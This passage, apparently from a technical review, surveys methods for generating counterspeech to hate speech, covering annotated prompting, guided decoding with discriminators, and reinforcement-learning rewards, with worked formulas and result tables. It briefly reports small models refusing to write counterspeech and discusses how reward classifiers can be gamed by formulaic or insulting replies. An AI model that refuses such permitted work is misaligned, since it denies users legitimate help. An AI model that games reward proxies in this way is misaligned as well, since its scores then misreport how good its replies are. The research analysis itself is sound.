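CoARL tries to build an understanding of the hateful post into the model's weights. Two systems from 2026 instead put that understanding into the text the model reads before it replies, where it seems to make more difference.

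The native speakers who rated Damo and colleagues' replies also chose their favourite of four replies to each post. Each reply came from a different prompt, which contained the post alone, the post with a one-line statement of the stereotype, the post with detailed annotations, or all three. Of the 225 votes across the three languages, 204 went to replies from the two prompts with annotations. Replies from the prompt that added only the one-line statement got 10 votes, one fewer than replies from the post alone.

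A classifier that estimated how strongly each English reply contradicted the post showed a similar pattern. For Llama, the average score rose from 0.153 with the post alone to 0.494 with the full prompt. For Ministral, adding only the one-line statement lowered the score from 0.516 to 0.236. Restating a stereotype without further analysis may lead a model to avoid the claim instead of rebutting it.

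These prompts don't specify an intent, so the experiment shows how to get a more relevant reply but not how to get a question instead of a denunciation. The annotations also came from people, whereas a working system would have to produce its own and would sometimes get them wrong.

FIRE, the system that Nath and colleagues built on FactualCS, does produce its own analysis. It uses two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and fine-tunes neither. The steps are:

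1. A small trained encoder finds similar posts in the training set and uses them to estimate the category of hate.
2. The first copy, the analyst, reads these examples and writes down the target group, the category, its reasoning and a search query. If the examples point to more than one category, it has to choose between the top two and justify the choice.
3. The system runs the search if the category calls for evidence.
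4. The second copy writes the reply from the post, the analysis, the examples and any evidence.

Nath and colleagues score this with a stricter measure than intent conformity. They count a reply as correct only if the system identified the right category of hate and a classifier finds the matching style in the reply.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| 7–8B models, prompt only | 0.19–0.22 |
| 7–8B models, prompt with five examples | 0.32–0.36 |
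| CoARL | 0.604 |
| HiPPrO | 0.622 |
| Best model fine-tuned with LoRA (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 0.632 |
| FIRE | 0.702 |
| FIRE without the analyst | 0.507 |

FIRE beat fine-tuned models more than four times the size of either of its agents. Removing the analyst lowered its score by almost 20 points, partly because the score depends on naming the category, which is the analyst's job. The measure probably also favours FIRE over systems that were never designed to name a category.

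In FIRE, however, the category of hate determines the style, so a user can't ask for a question where the system would use facts. Letting the user override that choice would be a natural extension, but Nath and colleagues don't test it. A developer could combine labelled fine-tuning, which so far has the best evidence for following a requested intent, with a written analysis, which has the best evidence for making the reply fit the post.

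### Replies that fit any post

High intent conformity can go together with formulaic writing. The classifier that Kumar and colleagues used agreed with the labels of 86% of human-written test replies, but it found the requested intent in about 93% of HiPPrO's replies. HiPPrO's replies are easier to classify than the human ones, as one would expect if the system had learned the most obvious markers of each intent and used them every time.

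Specific content helps, but a response can still include filler. In one of Nath and colleagues' examples, the post claims that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. A fine-tuned Llama model answers that Muslims are a diverse group and that "integration varies across countries", which partly concedes the point. FIRE gives a better answer by naming Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, since one counterexample refutes a claim about all Muslims. But it then adds that diversity enriches societies, which would fit almost any post about any group.

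Small models vary a lot in how often their replies are relevant and specific. In *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026) showed six models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters one example each and had 54 people rate the replies. The raters found 81% of the replies from Llama 3.2 3B relevant and specific, compared with 47% for Gemma 2 2B. Almost as many of Gemma's replies were relevant but generic. The raters often disagreed, so only large differences like this one are reliable.

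The smallest models sometimes failed in a worse and more basic way than missing the intent, by supporting the hateful post. Raters judged that 37% of the replies from SmolLM 135M did this, and 10% of the replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which is the same size as FIRE's agents.

Safety training can make a model refuse to write counterspeech. Llama 3.2 1B refused 10.1% of the time and the 3B version 4.5%, with messages such as "I cannot generate harmful content". A refusal has none of the four intents, but its toxicity score is close to zero, so refusals would count as successes in a test that reports only mean toxicity.

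### What fine-tuning can erase

Training on a new task can damage what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hengle and colleagues chose an adapter partly to avoid this. Training the adapter doesn't change $W$, so removing $BA$ restores the model from the first phase exactly. But while the adapter is active, the model uses $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and isn't guaranteed to explain a hateful post as well as before.

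A direct test of forgetting would repeat the seven explanation tasks with the adapter switched on. Hengle and colleagues report no such scores, only indirect evidence. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using the adapter, intent conformity fell only from 0.946 to 0.939, but BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to the human reference, fell from 0.868 to 0.809. Forgetting could explain the drop in BERTScore, but so could overfitting, since full fine-tuning adjusts far more weights on the same 9,532 replies.

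The emotion vectors can't alter HiPPrO's frozen intent prefixes, but they do take up some of the attention the prefixes would otherwise receive. Intent conformity was 0.928 after the emotion step, which suggests that the prefixes still controlled intent well.

Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's earlier safety training. Across the small models, Muhammad and colleagues measured a mean toxicity of 0.046 with a plain prompt and 0.098 after fine-tuning with LoRA, and some of the fine-tuned replies read as confrontational. The models may instead have copied the tone of the training replies. Toxicity fell in CoARL's base model, FLAN-T5, from 0.321 before CoARL's training to 0.101 after the two supervised phases. Whether fine-tuning on counterspeech makes a model more or less toxic seems to depend heavily on how toxic the model was beforehand.

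## Steering word choice with two discriminators

Developers can also steer a reply without changing the generator's weights. In guided decoding, the language model assigns probabilities to candidates for the next token, and a discriminator scores how well each candidate fits a desired property. The decoding rule combines the probabilities and scores to pick a token. The user can change the property or switch off the discriminator for each reply.

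### From Bayes' theorem to a decoding rule

Let $a$ be the wanted property, such as politeness. The model supplies $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, but the quantity we want is the probability of the next token in a reply that will turn out polite. Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; p(a \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p(a \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator doesn't involve the candidate $y_t$, so it is the same for every token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves the model's own probability multiplied by the chance that the reply, with this token added, will have the property. Most systems also raise that chance to a power $\omega$, the control strength:

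$$p_\omega(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; p(a \mid x, y_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

At $\omega = 0$ the discriminator has no effect, and at $\omega = 1$ the rule is exactly Bayes' theorem. Higher values quickly exaggerate the discriminator's preferences. If it scores two tokens 0.9 and 0.3, it favours the first by 3 to 1 at $\omega = 1$, by 9 to 1 at $\omega = 2$ and by about 59,000 to 1 at $\omega = 10$. Yang and Klein (2021) kept the strength at 1 in *FUDGE* because any other value departs from Bayes' theorem.

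### Scoring every token at once

An ordinary classifier would have to read the text again for each candidate token, and a typical vocabulary has more than 20,000. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a class-conditioned language model, which predicts text for a given label, such as "polite" or "impolite". They run it twice at each step, once per label, and compare the results. If the two labels are equally common, the score is

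$$p(a \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\prod_{j \le t} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, a)}{\prod_{j \le t} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, a) + \prod_{j \le t} p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, \bar a)}$$

where $\bar a$ is the opposite label. Suppose a reply could open with "Please", which has a probability of 0.04 under "polite" and 0.01 under "impolite". Its score is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The same two runs give a score for every other token in the vocabulary.

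The comparison also cancels whatever the two labels have in common. A model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely under both the positive and the negative label, so the comparison does not make the word more likely. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from such a model, it had trouble producing anything except film reviews. When they used it as a discriminator for GPT-2, they could make passages from books more positive or negative, and the passages still read like books.

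### CounterGeDi

Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied this method to counterspeech in *CounterGeDi*. They fine-tuned DialoGPT separately on three datasets of hate speech paired with replies: CONAN and two crowd-written datasets based on posts from Reddit and the social network Gab. They then trained six GPT-2 discriminators, one each for politeness, toxicity, joy, anger, sadness and fear. The discriminators' training texts didn't have to be counterspeech, so many were available, including 1.39 million posts labelled for politeness.

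DialoGPT generates the first ten tokens of each reply unguided so that the discriminators have some text to evaluate. The decoding rule applies from the eleventh token on. The strength is 1 when controlling a single property and 0.5 for each property when controlling two. For three, it is 0.3 for politeness, 0.3 for low toxicity and 0.4 for the emotion.

The table shows scores without and with steering. Each row gives results for steering one property, as measured by a separate classifier. Toxicity here is one minus the paper's non-toxicity score.

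| | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness (0–7) | 3.91 → 4.54 | 5.24 → 6.05 | 5.14 → 6.11 |
| Toxicity | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.19 → 0.15 |
| Joy | 0.18 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.77 |
| Anger | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.17 → 0.26 |
| Sadness | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.02 |

Every measure improved, but sadness and fear stayed close to zero. The toxicity discriminator was the weakest of the six. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.60, while the others scored at least 0.93.

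Human annotators also found the replies steered for politeness more polite on all three datasets. However, their average rating for joy on CONAN fell from 2.50 to 1.00 out of 5, although the classifier's score nearly doubled. They rated only 20 sets of replies for each property on each dataset, so this average is noisy.

The sample replies suggest another explanation, that steering can raise a discriminator's score by making the model name the emotion. One reply steered towards sadness reads, "it makes you sound uneducated. how sad." Most readers would hear contempt for the poster, despite the word "sad".

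### DART and the maximum-margin objective

DART (2024) extends guided decoding to intents, which CounterGeDi left out. As a large language model generates text, an intent-aware discriminator favours wording that matches the requested intent, and a hate-mitigating discriminator favours wording likely to reduce hate.

Mitigating hate is a broader aim than keeping toxicity low, because a courteous reply can leave the hateful claim unchallenged. Labeling whether a reply reduces hate is also harder than labeling whether it is a question, because the effect depends on how people react. DART's abstract reports excellent performance on both aims but gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much the discriminators add to a prompt that only names the intent. The formulas below are general forms and may differ from DART's.

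DART trains its discriminators with a maximum-margin relative objective. The training signal is the distance between a reply that meets the target and one that doesn't. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, a system that guides models through maths problems, use a loss of this kind:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_i \max\big\{0,\; \zeta - \big[D(r_i, s_i^{+}) - D(r_i, s_i^{-})\big]\big\}$$

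Here $r_i$ is the problem and the text so far, $s_i^{+}$ is a good continuation, and $s_i^{-}$ is a bad one. $D$ is the discriminator's score, and $\zeta$ is the margin by which the good continuation should outscore the bad one. Suppose the margin is 1 and the bad continuation scores 0.5. The loss is then zero if the good continuation scores 2.0, and 0.7 if it scores 0.8. Pairs that meet the margin add nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on pairs the discriminator doesn't yet separate by enough.

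Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so $D$ can't be read as a probability. Khalifa and colleagues therefore use $e^{D}$ in the decoding rule, where a constant added to every candidate's score cancels out.

The choice of bad examples matters a lot. Khalifa and colleagues found that deliberately corrupted solutions were too easy to spot and didn't help training, so they used the language model's own mistakes. For intent, IntentCONANv2's matched replies could supply pairs directly. But where its informative and positive replies overlap, the discriminator would have to separate them by the full margin based on a few words.

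### A worked example with two scores

With an intent score $d_I$ and a mitigation score $d_M$, both between 0 and 1, the decoding rule becomes

$$p(y_t) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(y_t)\; d_I(y_t)^{\omega_I}\; d_M(y_t)^{\omega_M}$$

Take three candidate tokens. The last three columns of the table give their final probabilities when both strengths are 0.5, 1 or 2.

| Token | Model | Intent | Mitigation | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
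|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

At strength 1, the products are 0.050, 0.144 and 0.042. Dividing each by their sum, 0.236, gives 0.21, 0.61 and 0.18. Token A originally had the highest probability, but B now does. C has the best intent score but comes last because its mitigation score is so low.

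### When the discriminators conflict

Multiplying the scores assumes that the two properties are independent, given the text so far. This is often false. If half of the possible continuations are angry, half are polite and none are both, the product is 0.25, but the true probability is zero.

The rule then tends to pick a compromise. A token that scores 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for politeness has a product of 0.09, as does a token with the opposite scores. A bland token that scores 0.4 on both has a higher product, 0.16.

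CounterGeDi had this problem when Saha and colleagues combined anger with politeness and low toxicity. Politeness fell to 3.06 on CONAN, 4.24 on Reddit and 4.11 on Gab, each well below its level without steering, while anger hardly changed. The lower strengths used for three properties can't explain the drop in politeness, since even weak steering towards politeness should be better than none.

Joy combined much better with politeness and low toxicity. Steering for all three produced more joy and less toxicity than steering for joy or low toxicity alone. Politeness was slightly lower than when it was the only target, but still above the unsteered level.

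The intent and mitigation discriminators are most likely to conflict on denouncing replies, because plain condemnation may use words that the mitigation discriminator scores badly. A developer could lower $\omega_M$ for that intent but would have to find the right value by testing.

*C³TG* (2025), a more recent system for general text, combines the outputs of a large language model and small evaluators during generation. It then improves the text using classifier scores and an explicit penalty for conflicting attributes, without retraining the large model. The paper reports better stability and toxicity suppression than earlier methods with fixed settings, though the penalty can't reconcile incompatible requests.

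### Scores for unfinished sentences

A discriminator has to evaluate a reply before it is complete. "You are" could begin a denunciation or an insult, and a classifier trained only on complete replies has not learned to evaluate such fragments.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that when a scoring model is trained only to prefer the better of two complete texts, its scores for partial texts can take any value. In an extreme case, the model scores every unfinished text as zero and gives a meaningful score only at the last token. It ranks complete texts perfectly but has no influence on any word before the last.

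To fix this, they also train on beginnings, cutting each pair of texts at every length and treating the beginning of the better text as better. With enough data, the difference between the scores of two beginnings reflects how likely the first is to lead to the preferred text. In their experiments, this guidance beat earlier token-by-token methods and performed about as well as two standard ways of retraining the language model on preferences.

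FUDGE had used the same idea in 2021. Yang and Klein trained its classifier on every prefix of each example, labelled with the property of the complete text. The classifier could therefore favour words that were likely to lead to text with the desired property. When asked to write about space, the system produced the phrase "mysterious ship" because it led easily to "Earth", even though "ship" wasn't on its list of space words.

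Even a discriminator trained on the beginnings of replies will be uncertain early on, because many replies start the same way whatever their intent. A good discriminator should therefore give nearly equal scores to most early candidates and leave the choice to the language model. CounterGeDi avoids unreliable early scores more crudely, by leaving the first ten tokens unguided. This would be a serious drawback for controlling intent, since ten tokens are about a quarter of an average reply in IntentCONANv2, and the first few words often establish that a reply is a question.

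GRACE guides larger units instead. Khalifa and colleagues argue that the correctness of a single token is often ill-defined, so they sample several complete reasoning steps and keep the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\beta)\log p_{\text{LM}}(s \mid r) + \beta\, D(r, s)$$

where $\beta$ sets the discriminator's weight. On a set of school maths problems, a small FLAN-T5 model guided this way solved 34.3%. The same model solved only 20.5% when a verifier of similar size chose among 40 finished solutions. A counterspeech system could do the same with sentences, which are much easier to judge for intent than single tokens.

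### Lost fluency at high strength

If $\omega$ is raised beyond some point to get more control, the text becomes much less fluent. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this attribute collapse in *Air-Decoding*. In one of their examples, a model steered towards negative sentiment starts by criticising a book and ends up repeating "waste of my time" and its variants.

They trace the problem to the discriminator scoring words that express the property higher than words that only hold a sentence together. After "The painting", a discriminator for positive sentiment scores "good" at 0.909 and "of" at 0.375, even though "of" is the more natural next word. At $\omega = 10$, this difference favours "good" by about 7,000 to 1, which would outweigh almost any difference in the language model's own probabilities.

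Zhong and colleagues narrow the gap by replacing each class-conditioned probability $p$ with $-1/\ln p$ before computing the score. "Good" then scores 0.667 and "of" scores 0.46, so at the same strength the preference for "good" over "of" is only about 40 to 1. The replacement doesn't change the order of tokens within each distribution.

They tested this on sentiment control with GPT-2. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

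| Method | Correct sentiment | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

DExperts (2021) steers word choice with one model trained on wanted text and another trained on unwanted text. GeDi's text nearly always had the right sentiment but was often barely readable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GeDi, because Zhong and colleagues ran it at a steering strength of 160.

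The damage was much milder at CounterGeDi's strength of 1. Saha and colleagues measured fluency with a classifier of grammatical acceptability, and steering for joy lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.72 on CONAN, from 0.75 to 0.70 on Reddit and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Gab. Steering for low toxicity raised the score on two of the three datasets. The replies also overlapped in wording with the human references about as much as before, but word overlap doesn't measure whether a reply still rebuts the post.

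### Cost per token, and when to retrain instead

Krause and colleagues timed generation with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Each token took 0.060 seconds without guidance and 0.095 seconds with GeDi, an increase of 58%. PPLM, an older method that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal state before each token, took 3.116 seconds. At these rates, a 100-token reply takes 6 seconds unguided, 9.5 with GeDi and more than five minutes with PPLM.

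Modern hardware is much faster, but discriminators still add computation. Each additional GeDi discriminator needs two more runs per token, so CounterGeDi's three-property setting needs six. FUDGE limits the added computation by using a small classifier and scoring only the language model's 200 most likely candidates.

Guided decoding is most useful when the examples of a property and the examples of counterspeech come from different sources. CounterGeDi could learn politeness from over a million ordinary posts, while a fine-tuned generator would have needed polite counterspeech or risked imitating the style of those posts. Users can also adjust the strength of the guidance for each reply, and developers can reuse the discriminator with a better language model that has the same tokens.

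Steering can also give better control than retraining. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets under strict rules for metre, rhyme and punctuation. The guided model followed all the rules in 44% of cases and a fine-tuned model in 21%, with equal scores for grammar. But those rules are unusually easy for a program to check, and the classifiers learned from 10 million generated texts, far more than the number of labelled replies to hate speech anyone has.

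For the four usual intents, retraining is the better choice if the developer can change the model's weights. In Hengle and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning already gave conformity above 0.9 without running a second model. Training also needs to be done only once, whereas guidance adds computation for every token. A developer who has a good classifier of finished replies can also use it as a reward in training.

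Guided decoding needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a commercial service that returns only finished text. This may be one reason counterspeech research has moved towards other methods. In their 2026 review of recent systems, Cima and colleagues mention reinforcement learning for factuality, retrieval of evidence and learned prefixes for emotion. Developers who run an open model themselves can still use guided decoding, which works best for them when users want to vary a property, such as politeness, from reply to reply.

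## Rewarding persuasive and non-toxic replies with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own replies, so it doesn't require the good example replies that supervised fine-tuning does. The model generates replies to hateful posts, a classifier or another program gives each reply a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. This is useful for properties like persuasiveness, which depend on the whole reply and are easier to score than to demonstrate in thousands of examples.

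### The reward in CoARL

After CoARL's two supervised phases, Hengle and colleagues train it further with three classifiers that score each finished reply:

- Stance ($PC$, for "pro-con") runs from −1 for a reply that contradicts the post to 1 for one that supports it. The classifier learned from 400,000 labelled examples.
- Argument quality ($AQ$) runs from 0 to 1. The model behind it learned from about 27,000 rated arguments and favours text that is grammatical, clear and concise and takes a definite position.
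- Toxicity ($T$) also runs from 0 to 1 and comes from Detoxify, a public software library.

The reward is the mean of the three scores, rescaled so that 1 is always best:

$$r = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{1-PC}{2} + AQ + (1-T)\right]$$

The formula printed in the paper closes the bracket too early, so it divides only the stance term by three. The formula above follows the paper's text, which describes a mean between 0 and 1.

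Only the stance score compares the reply with the post, so a polite, well-written paragraph about respect gets the same argument quality and toxicity scores whatever the post is about. With a neutral stance ($PC = 0$), an argument quality of 0.80 and a toxicity of 0.01, its reward would be 0.763.

### How PPO updates the model

Hengle and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats four steps:

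1. The model writes replies to a batch of posts, each with a requested intent.
2. The classifiers score the replies.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of supervised training.
4. It raises the probability of the tokens in replies that did better than expected and lowers it for those that did worse.

The penalised reward for a reply is

$$R(x,c,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,c)}$$

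where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen supervised model. Averaged over sampled replies, the logarithm is the KL divergence. CoARL starts with $\beta = 0.03$ and adjusts it during training. If a reply has become 148 times as likely as it was under the frozen model, the logarithm is 5 and the penalty is 0.15, which is large for a reward between 0 and 1.

To judge what "better than expected" means, PPO trains a value network that predicts the reward. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is the advantage, $A_t$. PPO then maximises

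$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x,c,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,c,y_{<t})}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model as it was when it wrote the reply. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, so a single batch can't change the model too much. CoARL sets $\epsilon$ to 0.25. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20. In a good reply, raising it above 0.25 doesn't improve the PPO objective any further, and in a bad reply, neither does lowering it below 0.15. The KL penalty limits the model's total drift over many rounds of updates.

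### When a strong argument outweighs an insult

Averaging lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. Take two invented replies to the same post:

| Reply | $PC$ | $AQ$ | $T$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | −0.1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.747 |
| Insulting | −0.9 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.767 |

The bland reply receives a reward of (0.55 + 0.70 + 0.99)/3 ≈ 0.75, and the insulting one receives (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.50)/3 ≈ 0.77. The insult lowers the non-toxicity score by 0.49, but the stronger stance and argument add 0.55, so the insulting reply gets the higher reward.

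The gap of 0.02 looks harmless, but its effect depends on $\beta$. For a fixed $\beta$, the model that maximises the penalised reward is

$$p^*(y \mid x,c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,c)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.03$, the gap multiplies the odds of the insulting reply by $e^{0.67}$, or about 1.9. A model that wrote the bland reply ten times as often as the insulting one before training would write it only about five times as often at the optimum. Real training moves toward this optimum but stops short of it.

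With the misprinted formula, the bland reply would score higher, 1.873 to 1.667, because stance would count for a third as much as each of the other two scores. If the training code contained the same error, CoARL optimised a noticeably different goal from the one described in the text.

Multiplying the three rescaled scores still gives the insulting reply a higher total, 0.404 to 0.381. Giving toxicity 1.2 times the weight of the other scores would reverse this result, but a slightly better-argued insult would score higher again.

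A threshold works better. If every reply with toxicity above 0.2 gets zero reward, no argument can make up for an insult. But if all of the model's sampled replies exceed the limit, it gets no signal about which is least bad. A softer version subtracts $\lambda \max(0, T - 0.2)$ from the reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the insulting reply's reward drops to 0.467, and a somewhat milder insult would score higher. Both versions make the toxicity classifier's mistakes more harmful, since a false alarm can ruin a good reply's score.

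### Constraints instead of weights

Developers can also set the limit directly and let training find the weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for general-purpose assistants, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Applied to counterspeech, with $r$ now covering only stance and argument quality, the problem would be

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[T(y)] \le \tau$$

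Training handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on toxicity that rises while average toxicity is above $\tau$ and falls towards zero when average toxicity is below $\tau$.

This limits only the average toxicity. If nine replies have a toxicity of 0.01 and the tenth has 0.80, the mean is 0.089, which meets a limit of 0.1 despite the abusive reply. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their initial model met the average limit even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit didn't make it safer. When they penalised every reply that exceeded the limit, the number of unsafe replies fell.

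*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is over the limit. This is simpler to run, but the limit still applies to the average cost, so safe replies can offset unsafe ones.

The more recent *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights for soft objectives with separate multipliers for hard constraints. For counterspeech, stance and argument quality could be the soft objectives and toxicity the hard constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off during decoding, without changing the model's parameters.

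These methods come from general alignment research, so we can still only guess how useful they are for counterspeech. A penalty on each reply seems the best fit, because people will see replies one at a time.

### What each reward changed

Hengle and colleagues retrained CoARL with one reward removed at a time. Lower stance scores mean stronger opposition to the post.

| Version | Stance | Argument quality | Toxicity | Intent conformity |
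|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | −0.112 | 0.815 | 0.101 | 0.946 |
| Complete CoARL | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 | 0.944 |
| No toxicity reward | −0.130 | 0.823 | 0.107 | 0.943 |
| No argument quality reward | −0.129 | 0.804 | 0.076 | 0.938 |
| No stance reward | −0.107 | 0.815 | 0.071 | 0.937 |

Reinforcement learning cut toxicity by a third, from 0.101 to 0.067. The toxicity reward was clearly responsible, because toxicity rose to 0.107 without it. The other improvements were small. The average scores imply that the mean reward rose from 0.757 to 0.774, and about two thirds of that gain came from lower toxicity.

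Intent conformity stayed flat because none of the rewards measures intent. A polite denunciation earns the same reward whether the user requested a denunciation or a question. The supervised training and the KL penalty probably kept the model following the requested intents. A developer could add an intent classifier's probability as a fourth term, but the model might then learn to satisfy the classifier by adding a question mark to a generic paragraph.

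The paper's own account of these results disagrees with its table in several places:

| Reward removed | Paper's text | Paper's table |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Argument quality rises | It falls from 0.824 to 0.815 |
| Argument quality | Toxicity falls slightly | It rises from 0.067 to 0.076 |
| Toxicity | Stance and argument quality improve slightly | Stance is unchanged and argument quality falls by 0.001 |

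The text concludes that some effective counterspeech may use offensive language. This is plausible, and it is the risk in the worked example, but the table gives no evidence for it. On average, CoARL became less toxic without losing argument quality, though there could still be individual replies in which a strong argument outweighed an insult.

The stance scores are hard to trust. CoARL is meant to oppose the post, but its average of −0.130 is close to neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, averaged 0.118, which would mean its replies slightly supported the hate. Yet those replies had the second-highest argument quality and the lowest toxicity of the systems tested. The classifier probably has trouble recognising opposition in diplomatic replies. If so, the stance reward pushes the model towards blunter wording.

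The test also used much the same measures as the training. The toxicity scores in both came from Detoxify, and Hengle and colleagues modelled the other two reward classifiers on the services they used for evaluation. The table therefore shows that CoARL learned to score well on its reward classifiers. The human evaluators preferred the complete system to the version without reinforcement learning, which is better evidence that the replies improved.

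### Rewarding the conversation that follows

A polite, well-argued reply can still start a fight. In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Luo and colleagues try to reward replies for two outcomes, a civil conversation afterward and the original poster returning with a comment that isn't hateful.

They measure incivility by counting each user's uncivil comments $u_i$ and civil comments $c_i$ in the conversation after the reply:

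$$S = 0.8\sum_i \sqrt{u_i} \;-\; 0.2\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}$$

Because of the square roots, uncivil comments from several people count for more than the same number from one person. Three from one person add about 1.7 to the first sum, while one each from three people add 3 in total.

Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on real Reddit conversations to predict the outcome from the post and the reply, because testing machine-written replies by posting them would have been difficult and arguably unethical. When the goal is low incivility, the reward is 2 if predicted incivility is low, 1 if it is medium and 0 if it is high. When the goal is to have the hateful poster return without hate, the reward is 2 if the classifier predicts that outcome, 1 if it predicts no return and 0 if it predicts a hateful return. They then used these rewards to train Llama 2 7B with PPO and a KL penalty.

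The table shows the share of 2,843 test cases in which the classifiers predicted each outcome:

| Method | Low incivility | Non-hateful return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 18% |
| Prompt asking for low incivility | 54% | 49% |
| The same prompt, best of ten replies by predicted civility | 86% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on replies that led to civil conversations | 18% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning for low incivility | 77% | 71% |
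| Reinforcement learning for non-hateful return | 67% | 62% |
| Human-written replies | 27% | 37% |

Reinforcement learning did far better than fine-tuning. Selecting the best of ten replies did even better on low incivility and needed no training, but the model has to write ten replies to every post. Oddly, training for low incivility produced more predicted non-hateful returns than training for those returns directly. Both rewards may mostly favour the same polite style.

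The classifiers are weak. When the incivility classifier predicts low incivility, it is right only 32% of the time, and it finds only 27% of the actual low-incivility cases. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models picked the better of two replies reasonably well, with F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.75. This makes the comparison between methods more credible, but a figure like 77% doesn't predict how often real conversations would stay civil.

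Human judgements ranked the methods differently. Two assistants rated 50 replies from each of three systems:

| Method | Suitable | Relevant | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, best of ten | 50% | 88% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74% | 76% | 72% |

The best-of-ten system had the highest predicted civility but the lowest human rating for effectiveness, partly because it often wrote essays or letters instead of comments. The model fine-tuned on CONAN had a predicted civility of only 23%, yet the assistants rated it at least as effective as the one trained by reinforcement learning. Those two differed by only four replies out of 50, which could be due to chance.

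*Echoes of Discord* (2025) looks more closely at how hateful posters react to replies. It finds that second-person pronouns and negative words in a reply are tied to whether the poster comes back, and that reactions are much easier to predict when the model also sees the earlier conversation. Hong and colleagues' reward uses only the post and the reply, so adding the earlier conversation would be an obvious improvement. Large language models predicted reactions less well than the older and smaller BERT, even after fine-tuning, so a larger reward model isn't necessarily better.

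### GRPO and Controlled-Literacy

Several newer projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024 that needs no value network. The model writes several replies to the same post, and each reply's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipping and KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. If a group contained only the bland and insulting replies from the earlier example, the insulting one would get an advantage of +1 and the bland one −1, just as they would if their rewards differed by 0.5 instead of 0.02. If all replies get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

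*Speaking at the Right Level* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO for Controlled-Literacy, a system that answers health misinformation and adapts each reply to readers with low, medium or high health literacy. It doesn't deal with hate speech, but the control problem is similar, with reading level in place of intent.

Half of the reward comes from readability. The Flesch-Kincaid Reading Ease score, $F$, is higher for easier text, and each audience has a target range from $L$ to $R$, such as 80 to 100 for low literacy:

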